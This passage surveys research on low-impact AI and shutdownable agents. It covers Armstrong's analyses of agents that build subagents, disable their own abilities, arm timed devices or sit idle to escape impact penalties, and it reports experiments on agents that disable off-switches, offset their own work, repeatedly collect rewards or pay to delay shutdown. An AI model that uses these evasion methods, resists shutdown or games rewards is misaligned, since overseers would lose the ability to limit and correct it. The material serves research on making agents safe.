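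If A had never acted, it would still be 8 turns from the red button, so V(s′) is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Armstrong first considers a penalty on gains only, max(V(s) − V(s′), 0). After seven moves along the short corridor, A is one step from the red button, so V(s) is 0.9 and the penalty for that turn is 0.47. The discounted penalties for the seven moves total about 0.99, while the blue button is worth 0.39. With a penalty weight of 1, A does better to take the long corridor, which never brings it within 8 turns of the red button.

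But A can also assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby and program this subagent to walk along the short corridor to the blue button, ignoring any orders. The subagent passes one step from the red button, but A can't make it press that button. V(s) measures how soon someone would press the red button if A tried its best to make that happen. A itself is still 8 turns away, so V(s) stays at 0.43 and the penalty is 0. If building and starting the subagent takes five turns, the subagent reaches the blue button on turn 14, which is worth 0.23. The plan beats the long corridor if building and starting the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns.

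This strategy would fail if the subagent took orders from A. While the subagent stood next to the red button, A could shout "go south!" and the subagent would press it in one turn, so V(s) would rise to 0.9. A avoids the penalty only by giving up command of the subagent, just as Schelling's house buyer gained by making himself unable to pay more.

A also has to keep V(s) steady during construction. A half-built robot that A could reprogram might offer a quicker way to press the red button, which would increase the penalty. In Armstrong's method, A therefore programs the subagent as early as possible, makes the program hard to change, and attaches the legs last. A programs the subagent to do nothing until it sees that A is not heading for the button. If A did head there, the subagent would stay out of the way, so A's best route would still take 8 turns.

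A can avoid the penalty without a subagent. Armstrong's general point is that if a penalty depends on what an agent could do later, the agent can escape it by restricting what it can do later. Suppose A can disable its own ability to turn. Once it does, it can walk straight past the red button but can never step onto it, so V(s) is 0 and there is no gain to penalize. If disabling this ability takes one turn of the game, A reaches the blue button on turn 10.

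| A's plan | Reward | Penalty on gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along the short corridor | 0.39 | at least 0.99 | at most −0.60 |
| Walk along the long corridor | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Build a subagent in five turns | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Give up turning and take the short corridor | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

If the designers remove the one-way door, the far end of the long corridor is also within 8 turns of the red button. A then gets a penalty for walking to the blue button by either route, but its subagent can still walk there without one.

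Unlike the contractor's demolition order, A's commitment leaves the baseline unchanged. It changes what would happen if A now pursued the auxiliary reward. A never pursues that reward, so it loses nothing by making itself bad at it.

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an example with higher stakes. A robot walks down a long corridor lined with alcoves, and any robot that steps onto the glowing square in an alcove can teleport anywhere from then on. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. Moving closer to an alcove increases the robot's measured power, so with a heavy enough penalty it zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest one. If it can build a subagent, it stays where it is, still two moves from an alcove, while the subagent steps into one and teleports to the goal.

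### What still binds the subagent

The penalty still limits how much auxiliary reward A and its subagent can earn. If v is the auxiliary reward that A's actual behaviour will bring, then A's best plan for pressing the red button must bring at least v, because A could carry on with what it is doing. So v ≤ V(s). If the penalty on gains is zero, then V(s) ≤ V(s′), so v ≤ V(s′). In the first grid, A and its subagent together can't earn more than 0.43 from the red button without a penalty.

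Armstrong shows this by moving the red button to the middle of the short corridor, 7 turns from A, where any robot taking that route has to step on it. The baseline value is therefore 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If the subagent sets off down the short corridor, A could get the button pressed just by waiting. As the subagent approaches the button, V(s) rises towards 1 and the penalty rises towards 0.52. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, A does better by sending the subagent the long way round.

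The penalty was supposed to stop A from being able to press the button, but now it only stops A and its subagent from pressing it. The remaining protection depends on the auxiliary reward. Suppose the reward is for staying on the button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can cross the button without a penalty by pausing on it for one extra turn. A can't use the same trick, because V(s) is calculated as if A does whatever earns the auxiliary reward, which would mean leaving after an odd number of turns.

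A designer could try to choose auxiliary rewards that rise whenever a machine takes over a large part of the world. Randomly chosen rewards don't have this property, so a powerful subagent might be able to keep all of them near their baseline values while doing many other things.

### Losing power

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, max(V(s′) − V(s), 0), so it penalizes an agent for restricting itself. When A disables its ability to turn, V(s) falls from 0.43 to 0, and A incurs a penalty of 0.43 at every time step from then on.

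A subagent doesn't get around this. Armstrong moves the red button to 15 turns away, which makes the baseline 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, and supposes that A can give the subagent legs only by giving up its own. If the subagent ignores orders and doesn't reach the red button within 15 turns, V(s) falls below the baseline. If it does reach the button in time, V(s) doesn't fall below the baseline until the button is pressed. The button gives its reward only once, so after that V(s) is 0 and A incurs a penalty of 0.21 per turn.

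A can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys it. A could still order the subagent to press the red button, so A's measured ability is intact. It can also order the subagent to walk past the red button to the blue one. This doesn't defeat the penalty, because A really has kept the ability the designers wanted it to keep.

Let V_A be the best that A could do with the subagent's program fixed, and let V_pair be the best that the two could do if both pursued the auxiliary reward. The pair can do at least as well as A could, so V_pair ≥ V_A. If A incurs no penalty for losses, then V_A ≥ V(s′), so V_pair ≥ V(s′). A lower bound on A's power therefore also applies to the pair, but an upper bound does not, because V_A ≤ V(s′) puts no limit on V_pair. For example, when the subagent in the first grid is next to the red button, V_A is 0.43 and V_pair is 0.9.

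Attainable utility penalizes both increases and decreases in V_A, so A has to keep V_A exactly at the baseline. This is easy in the first grid, where A stays at the start with its legs on and V_A remains 0.43 while the subagent walks to the blue button. If the robots share one pair of legs, the subagent must be programmed to press the red button whenever A asks, but always to take exactly 8 turns to do so. If it were three steps away when A gave the order, it would first wait five turns. Armstrong compares this to spending your cash while keeping a bank card that could always replace it.

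A real system would have many auxiliary rewards, and keeping them all level would be much harder. Armstrong has no proof that an agent could always do this, but argues that a capable agent probably could, since the subagent can be intelligent too and nobody has shown that it is impossible. Almost any useful plan would incur some penalty, so a subagent is worth building even if it only reduces the penalty without eliminating it.

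This is therefore a bigger problem for attainable utility than for relative reachability, because attainable utility was mainly meant to limit power. Armstrong was surprised that even half of it survived. The weakness comes from the choice of f, so designers could remove it by penalizing only losses in attainable utility, but nothing would then discourage the agent that hides in the factory.

Relative reachability has a different problem with power. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) accept Armstrong's result but point out that relative reachability lets an agent become more powerful, and that a powerful enough agent can do a lot of damage while keeping its options open. A robot that learns to make perfect copies of any vase can smash as many vases as it likes, because it can still reach a world with all the vases intact.

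### Twenty billion questions

Relative reachability and attainable utility are indexical measures, meaning they are defined by what this particular agent could do. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had earlier proposed comparing facts about the world instead. They suggested describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. This measure became known as "twenty billion questions".

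The AI starts up only if a signal gets through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The AI maximizes u − μR, where u is its score for the task, μ is the weight of the penalty, and

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|.

Here V_w is the complete list of values that the variables take in world w. Suppose the only variable is whether the stock exchange closes higher. If the chance is 50% when the AI is off and 52% when it is on, R is 0.02. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by the number of paperclips it would produce.

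A subagent doesn't help the AI here, because no agent appears in the formula. If the subagent moves the stock exchange, R rises by as much as if the AI had moved it directly. If the only variable in Armstrong's first grid were whether anyone has pressed the red button, A could walk along the short corridor itself without a penalty, so it would have no reason to build a subagent. An AI might want to send a subagent somewhere too remote to affect any of the variables, but it would have the same reason to go there itself.

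The first difficulty is choosing the variables. They can't be too closely connected to whether the AI is on, which rules out the AI's own electricity use, though a whole county's might work. They also have to respond early because, as Armstrong and Levinstein concede, an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set every variable to its expected value. The variables need to be so numerous and varied that the AI can't take control without disturbing some of them.

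Choosing the weight μ is also risky. If the designers start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it in search of useful behavior, they might lower it a million times with no effect and find that the next step takes the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting, because news that the AI has done anything might affect economic policy or the future development of AI, and the AI may be able to predict those effects.

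Designers also need to get some work out of an AI built to have no effect on the world. One option is to exempt its message, O, by comparing P(V_w | X, O) with P(V_w | not X, O), where X means the AI is on. When the AI is off, a random text generator replaces it, so the same message could still appear. This blocks every route to influence except the message, which can be arbitrarily dangerous.

A safer option is to exempt only a successful result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random draw makes the choice if the AI is off. The draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the stock that does best. The AI must then keep the world in which its advice succeeds close to the world in which the draw picked the best stock. The AI makes a good result much more likely, but that result could have happened without it.

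Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, that help aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice calculates one coordinate and Bob the other. Each is required to have a low impact only in the case where the other is off. In that case the laser would miss because it lacked the other coordinate, so giving the right answer would have almost no effect. Both give the right answer, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if they are robots that can walk around, because each would see that the other was on while having to act as though it were off.

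The baseline can be open to manipulation because it depends on what people would do if the AI failed to start. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that people would probably try again. Suppose they would switch on a similar AI three months later. If the first AI and its replacement would each build a bomb that destroys the world after four months, the world would be destroyed whether or not the first signal got through, so the bomb would add little to R. This resembles the contractor's second crew, which would have stripped the site if he had stayed at home. The AI can't order its replacement to build the bomb, but two copies of the same program that follow functional decision theory could both build one.

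### Turner's replies

Turner accepted that an agent could make its measured power differ from its real power. In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called this the main open challenge in impact measurement, but compared it to a design flaw that a better formula might remove.

Turner's proposed repair is to use the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward, and to penalize increases in the agent's ability to earn it, because an agent usually wants power in order to do its own task better. An agent loses nothing by becoming unable to press a red button it doesn't care about, but if it becomes unable to do its task, it fails at the task.

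In Armstrong's grid, the penalty would now depend on the blue button. If A had never acted, it would be 9 turns from the button, which gives a baseline of 0.39. If a subagent sets off for the button, A can earn the reward just by waiting, so V(s) rises towards 1. V(s) would rise in the same way if A walked there itself, so using a subagent no longer hides this change from the penalty. But with the inaction baseline, A would incur a penalty for any progress on its task. Turner's version avoids this by comparing each action with a single noop and leaving out the reward that the action earns immediately. Armstrong found that an agent could exploit this comparison too.

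Turner tested the repair in a small grid where an agent can disable its off-switch. An agent with the original penalty disabled the switch whenever the penalty's weight was 1 or less, and one with the new penalty disabled it only when the weight was 0.125 or less. Critics objected that this was very little evidence. They also argued that the new penalty gives up one of the main purposes of an impact measure. If vases have nothing to do with the agent's task, breaking them doesn't affect its ability to do that task, so it can break them without penalty. Turner thinks catastrophes come from agents seeking power, so limiting power matters more than protecting vases.

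Turner also agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is an agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do so. Turner was fairly optimistic, because several objections that had looked fatal to attainable utility had proved fixable.

### Subagents, boulders and people

Designers might instead include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. The subagent in the short corridor is one step from the red button, so a formula that included its abilities would give 0.9. But the formula would first have to identify the subagent. Armstrong points out that A could get the same result by rolling a boulder down the corridor. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south, since its momentum determines where it goes, much as a hard-wired robot's program determines where the robot goes.

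A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures* argued that the loophole exists because the penalty can't distinguish subagents from humans. If the formula covered everyone who might press the red button, A would have a reason to keep people away from the button. If it covered only machines, A could persuade a person to press it, as Naiff and Goel also point out. The commenter gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on his age and many other things, and the commenter expected that a reliable impact measure would need to include much of this detail.

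Turner replied that responsibility is a distraction when measuring impact, and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. That reasonably answers the worry that a short formula can't cope with a complicated world, but it doesn't help with an agent that deliberately looks for someone the formula leaves out. "Twenty billion questions" avoids the problem because any effect on its variables adds to the penalty, even if the AI persuades a person to cause it.

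## The stepwise inaction baseline: comparing with one skipped action

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if an agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. It moves the branch point from the start of the agent's activity to the previous time step. Researchers introduced it to stop agents from undoing their own work. But an agent that does nothing always matches this baseline, so after building a subagent, it can stop acting and incur no further penalty.

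### Interference and offsetting

The simplest impact penalties compare the world with its starting state, which gives an agent a reason to stop other people from changing it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a small grid called Sushi. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, states that contain it can no longer be reached, and the agent would be penalized for this, so it knocks the dish off the belt.

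The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had never acted. But it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own actions to return to the baseline. In a second grid, Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent gets a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

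### Comparing each action with a noop

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. If the agent's last action took the world from state sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, the baseline s′ₜ is the state that a noop would have produced from sₜ₋₁. The agent incurs a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the step when it earns the reward. At the next step, the vase is already safe in both the actual and baseline states, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues considered it an advantage that doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

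This comparison misses delayed effects. If a robot takes a vase off a shelf and puts it on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline history too. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts the states that would follow if the agent took only noops from then on. The designer computes one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compares them. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V(s) in the deviation measure with a weighted average over the rollout,

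RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is s itself and sₖ is the state after k noops.

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, and γ is 0.9. If the vase stays on the shelf, RV is 1. If the robot puts it on a belt that will break it two steps later, RV is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The robot therefore incurs a penalty of 0.81 when it puts the vase on the belt, and none when the vase breaks.

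Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. To show why some lookahead is necessary, they use the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Without a rollout, disabling the switch at the first step carries a penalty of only 1, because after one noop the agent could still disable it at the second. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their γ of 0.996. In their experiments, an agent without rollouts disabled the switch.

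### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines: the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction. They combined each with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, which is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration declining to zero over the first 9,000. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that worked best, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled performance so that 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score for the unsafe behaviour.

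They also used a third grid, Box, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can still move it. The table shows how agents behaved under the standard discounted forms of relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
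| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box movable |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back on the belt | Keeps the box movable |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box movable |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi, 0.98 on Vase and 0 on Box. Unreachability also scored 0 on Box with every baseline. The agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes, so it can never restore the original state, and both paths incur the maximum penalty.

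Relative reachability without discounting also passed all three tests when used with the inaction baseline, because it penalizes only irreversible changes. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurs no penalty and has nothing to offset. Designers who also want to penalize reversible changes need the stepwise baseline or some other way to prevent offsetting.

None of this is evidence about commitment devices, because the agents could walk around, push things and wait, but could not build a subagent. The same is true of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested.

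### The idle agent

Armstrong described the attack in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. If the agent takes a noop, sₜ and s′ₜ are the same state, because each is the result of a noop from sₜ₋₁. Every deviation measure between them is therefore 0. An agent that has built a subagent can take noops forever and incur no penalty, whatever the subagent does.

This defeats even "twenty billion questions", which compares facts about the world and which a subagent could not evade under the inaction baseline. If a subagent crashes the Shanghai stock exchange while its maker does nothing, the exchange also crashes in the stepwise baseline. In a world with chance events, the two states may differ by luck, so an idle agent may still incur some penalty, but that penalty still doesn't measure the agent's own effect on the world.

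The contractor's demolition order worked because he placed it before the branch point. With the stepwise baseline, the branch point moves forward at every step, so the baseline soon includes the subagent and everything it has done so far.

### Building the subagent for free

The agent can incur a penalty only while it is building the subagent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how to avoid this penalty too. Robot A programs its subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever A wants. As before, the only auxiliary reward gives 1 the first time any robot presses a red button.

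Suppose the button is two turns away from A, so V is 0.9², or 0.81. At each step of construction, A could reach the button in two turns whether it has just fitted a part or just waited, so V is 0.81 in both cases and the penalty is 0. The penalty is also 0 when A switches the subagent on, because A could still reach the button before the subagent moves. A then does nothing, and two turns later the subagent can do anything, including press the red button. Unlike the inaction baseline, the stepwise baseline doesn't limit how much auxiliary reward A and the subagent can earn.

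If the button is further away, the subagent needs a more careful program. It could watch A and, if A ever headed for the button, help or hinder A just enough to keep V unchanged. Or it could respond by dismantling itself, leaving A as able to press the button as if A had never built a subagent. A never heads for the button, so the subagent never has to do either.

Turner's proposed repair, which uses the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward, has the same weakness. Armstrong pointed out that A can avoid a penalty for building a helpful subagent by making its program depend on when A finishes it. Suppose A can finish on turn 10. If it does, the subagent holds A back for one turn before starting on the task. If A pauses and finishes on turn 11, the subagent starts immediately. Work begins on turn 12 either way, so continuing is worth no more than pausing and the penalty is 0.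 Turner acknowledged that none of the other improvements to the design had solved this problem, but considered this only weak evidence that nobody could.

### When rollouts help

With rollouts, A may incur a penalty when it switches the subagent on, because one rollout contains an active subagent and the other doesn't. Whether A can avoid this penalty depends on what the designers assume A will do during the rollout.

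Suppose A patrols a corridor in both rollouts. A can program the subagent to preserve A's ability to earn the auxiliary reward as long as A patrols, and to act without this constraint if A ever does anything else. The subagent then makes no difference to V, so A incurs no penalty. In reality, A stands still, which immediately releases the subagent from the constraint.

If the rollouts use noops, this trick fails, because A actually takes noops once the subagent is running. The subagent can't distinguish the rollout from reality, so it must behave the same way in both. The stepwise baseline then works like an inaction baseline that starts when A creates the subagent, and it fails for the same reason to limit the subagent's power.

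Armstrong later suggested that A could free the subagent with a small signal, a nearly harmless action that A would not take in a rollout. But the signal is an action, so the penalty compares it with a noop. The rollout after the signal includes everything the freed subagent would do, and A would receive a penalty for any effect this had on V.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object to noop rollouts for another reason. An agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing in the rollout, because it has to do nothing once it is in the air. They propose using the agent's current policy instead. This would not reopen the loophole, because the agent would again behave the same way in the rollout as in reality. A fixed policy that the agent doesn't intend to follow, even a sensible one, would let the subagent tell the rollout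 from reality.

### Is a penalty at creation enough?

Krakovna replied to Armstrong that nobody should expect the stepwise baseline to work without rollouts, since it then misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. With rollouts, an agent can escape the penalty only for subagents that never earn any auxiliary reward. Designers can therefore choose a reward that any active subagent would earn. Krakovna's example is a reward for reaching any state except the one just before the agent creates the subagent. If nothing else is happening, only the rollout with the subagent leaves that state.

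In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which may be impossible. Krakovna answered that the designers only need to recognize the starting state. That seems right if nothing else in the world moves, but if clouds drift past or people walk by, the world leaves its starting state in both rollouts, and the reward no longer reveals the subagent.

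Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. Creating a subagent must incur a larger penalty than doing the task safely, not just some penalty. Suppose the task is worth 1. The safe plan is to do it directly in ten steps with a penalty of 0.08 each, for a total of 0.8, while creating a subagent incurs a single penalty of 0.3. With a weight of 1 on the penalty, the safe plan scores 0.2 and the subagent plan scores 0.7. If the designers raise the weight to 2, the safe plan scores −0.6 and the subagent plan still scores 0.4. Raising the weight would therefore rule out the safe plan before the subagent plan.

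Armstrong expects the penalty for the subagent to be small in practice, because an intelligent machine can control its effect on the auxiliary rewards much more precisely than is possible with most ordinary actions. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and claimed only that, with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the subagent's effects. Neither of them tested how large that penalty would be in a realistic environment.

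### The winding road

Doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a noop at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

With rollouts, the agent may also incur a penalty at every bend in the road, because each turn of the wheel prevents a crash that would have happened in the baseline. Krakovna pointed out that this gives the agent a reason to build a subagent. If the subagent drives while the agent does nothing, the car stays on the road in both the actual history and the baseline, and these penalties stop.

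Lindner and colleagues consider this problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control. The ordinary inaction baseline can fail too, for example if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. A baseline that keeps the car on the road would help, but someone has to design a suitable baseline for each task.

An agent could also create a winding road on purpose. Suppose ten vases stand between a robot and its goal. The robot builds a press that will crush all ten on any turn when the robot does nothing. Without rollouts, arming the press incurs little or no penalty, since the vases are still intact one step later and the robot can keep them intact by moving. From then on, every noop would destroy all ten vases, so the robot can walk through any of them without a penalty. The press works like the second crew that the contractor hired to strip the site if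 he stayed at home.

Noop rollouts would penalize the robot for all ten vases when it arms the press, but it could reduce this penalty by using a slow timer. With the averaging formula above, a device that will break a vase after T steps incurs a penalty of γᵀ per vase. When γ is 0.9, this is 0.81 for a two-step timer but only about 0.005 for a fifty-step one. If the rollout covers only a fixed number of steps, a timer that runs longer than the rollout incurs no penalty. The robot can then let the timer run out, or break the vases itself on the last step for a further penalty of 0.1 each. Setting γ to 0.99 raises the penalty for a fifty-step timer to about 0.61, so designers can penalize slow timers heavily if they are willing to predict far enough ahead.

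### Moving the branch point back

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later recommended against using the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their main example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. But once it is outside, the baseline includes an open door and a vase about to break. The agent has already been penalized for the damage and gains nothing by closing the door to prevent it.

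The same problem applies to subagents. Once an agent has incurred the penalty for creating one, it has no reason to switch the subagent off, even if it easily could.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to run the baseline from the start, when the door was closed. This allows the agent to undo harmful side effects, but it also brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. To prevent that, they suggest changing the task reward so that the agent earns it for every step the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. Krakovna told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that in an early version of the Vase grid, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. Krakovna now blames the offsetting partly on a badly designed reward.

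Lindner and colleagues see several problems with this solution. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore side effects after the task is finished. Some tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing also has a reason to avoid being shut down. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and discouraging the agent only from undoing those. The intact vase is a consequence of the rescue, whereas opening the door is just a step on the way to the shop. They don't yet know how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal.

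Another option is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. Rescuing the vase earns a reward, so the safe vase becomes part of the new baseline. Opening the door doesn't, so the agent still has a reason to close it. This works only if rewards are rare and come when the agent has achieved something.

Each restart also gives the agent a new chance to use a commitment device. If it builds a subagent before earning a reward, the subagent becomes part of the next baseline, and the agent can then avoid a penalty by doing nothing. Designers can add a rollout at each restart to catch the subagent's later effects, but the agent may still be able to choose when to earn the reward. Krakovna told AXRP that restarting the baseline felt "a bit hacky" and that finding the right baseline was still an open problem.

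### Future tasks

The future-task method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns an extra reward based on how well it could complete a randomly chosen future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. In the simplest version, each task is to reach a particular state of the world, and all states are equally likely to be chosen.

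On its own, this reward encourages interference, because the agent could do more future tasks if nobody ate the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one gets its reward only when both have finished. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs 5 steps. A real agent that needs 8 steps gets 0.43, while one that needs 3 gets 0.59, the same as if it had needed 5. If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can't complete any task that requires it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

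Formally, an extra reward creates an interference incentive if, when the agent has no task, some policy earns more of that reward than the default policy does. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method creates no such incentive in a deterministic world, because the agent can never earn more than γ^(n′) and earns exactly that by following the default policy.

In their experiments, an agent without the reference agent took the sushi in every episode, while an agent with it left the sushi alone. Both agents avoided side effects in Vase, Box and a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. The exact method needed too much memory for a puzzle with three of each, so the researchers estimated the rewards with a neural network. The agent using these estimates still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

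In a deterministic world, the future-task method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The agent therefore can't erase a subagent's effects by doing nothing, because the reference agent never built a subagent. However, the method doesn't stop the agent from gaining power.

The proof also doesn't cover chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. We want the agent to let this happen if it would have happened anyway, and to leave the vase intact otherwise. This requires a separate baseline for each occasion. Researchers can replay the same random events with a different policy in a simulation, but not in the real world. Lindner and colleagues instead suggest comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, since in a chaotic environment even a harmless movement can eventually change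 the weather. But the agent's baseline would then be a 10% chance of a broken vase on every occasion, whether or not the person was about to walk in.

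## Shutdown designs that pay no counterfactual compensation

Two recent designs for agents that accept shutdown avoid the compensation that utility indifference relies on. One trains an agent to have no preference about when it shuts down, and the other ranks deference to people above the agent's other objectives. Neither requires an estimate of the utility the agent would have received if nobody had pressed the button. Commitment devices can still benefit the agent, because an agent of the first kind can change what each possible shutdown time indicates about its luck, and the second design's penalties use a counterfactual baseline.

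### Preferences only between histories of equal length

If an agent values a short life and a long one exactly equally, adding one paperclip to the long life makes the agent prefer it and perhaps resist shutdown. The compensation term is meant to keep the two values exactly equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes agents that would still have no preference between the two lives after any such change.

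A history here is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps it contains. Thornley's condition, POST, requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, and none between histories of different lengths. "Preference" refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A person might likewise pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint.

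Outside training, an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles over histories. For these cases, Thornley adds the principle that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe the ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel in favour of one. Together with POST, this principle implies a condition called Neutrality. Suppose the same lengths are possible under options X and Y. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each length, and likes it more given at least one, it always chooses X, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

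In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time and allows shutdown, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip in each column.

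Neutrality gives no answer when an option is better at one length and worse at another, as most investments are. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes

Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ),

where Xₗ is what option X offers given length l and uₗ is the agent's utility function for histories of that length. Trainers can scale the functions so that the agent acts as if each length had a particular fixed probability. This improves on utility indifference, whose agent plans as if nobody will press the button. A neutral agent can take early shutdown into account, but it acts as if it can't make it more or less likely.

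Ignoring how its actions affect the chance of shutdown makes the agent reckless. Suppose honest work earns the user $1 today and theft earns $2, and whichever the agent chooses, it will earn another $100 tomorrow if it is still running. Theft raises the chance of a shutdown tonight from 1% to 99%. The agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft.

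### Training for neutrality

Thornley and colleagues train for POST with a reward called DReST. The agent attempts the same task many times. Each reward is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose, multiplied by a factor that shrinks each time the agent repeats that length. If the factor shrinks by a tenth with each repeat, a length the agent has already chosen three times gives 73% of the reward of one it has never chosen. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can spread them out only by choosing at random.

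*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* tested this on simple agents in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested it on neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In October 2026 they reran the language-model tests with larger models, after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results.

In the grids, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. A score measures how randomly the agent chooses between run lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. Ordinary agents scored 0, while DReST agents scored 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. On new grids, the DReST agents were also 11% and 17% better than ordinary agents at collecting the coins available in the run length they chose.

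The language models were trained on 2,048 prompts that let them choose when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. On new prompts of the same kind, the four DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. The DReST models still nearly always delivered the better work.

A harder test gave the models a choice they had not been trained on. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where its work scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, where its work scores 9. It can write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but writing it takes time, which lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes its average score writes it and a neutral one doesn't. A second set of prompts offered smaller gains, of 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table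 shows how often each model accepted lower scores for each shutdown time in order to influence its shutdown.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
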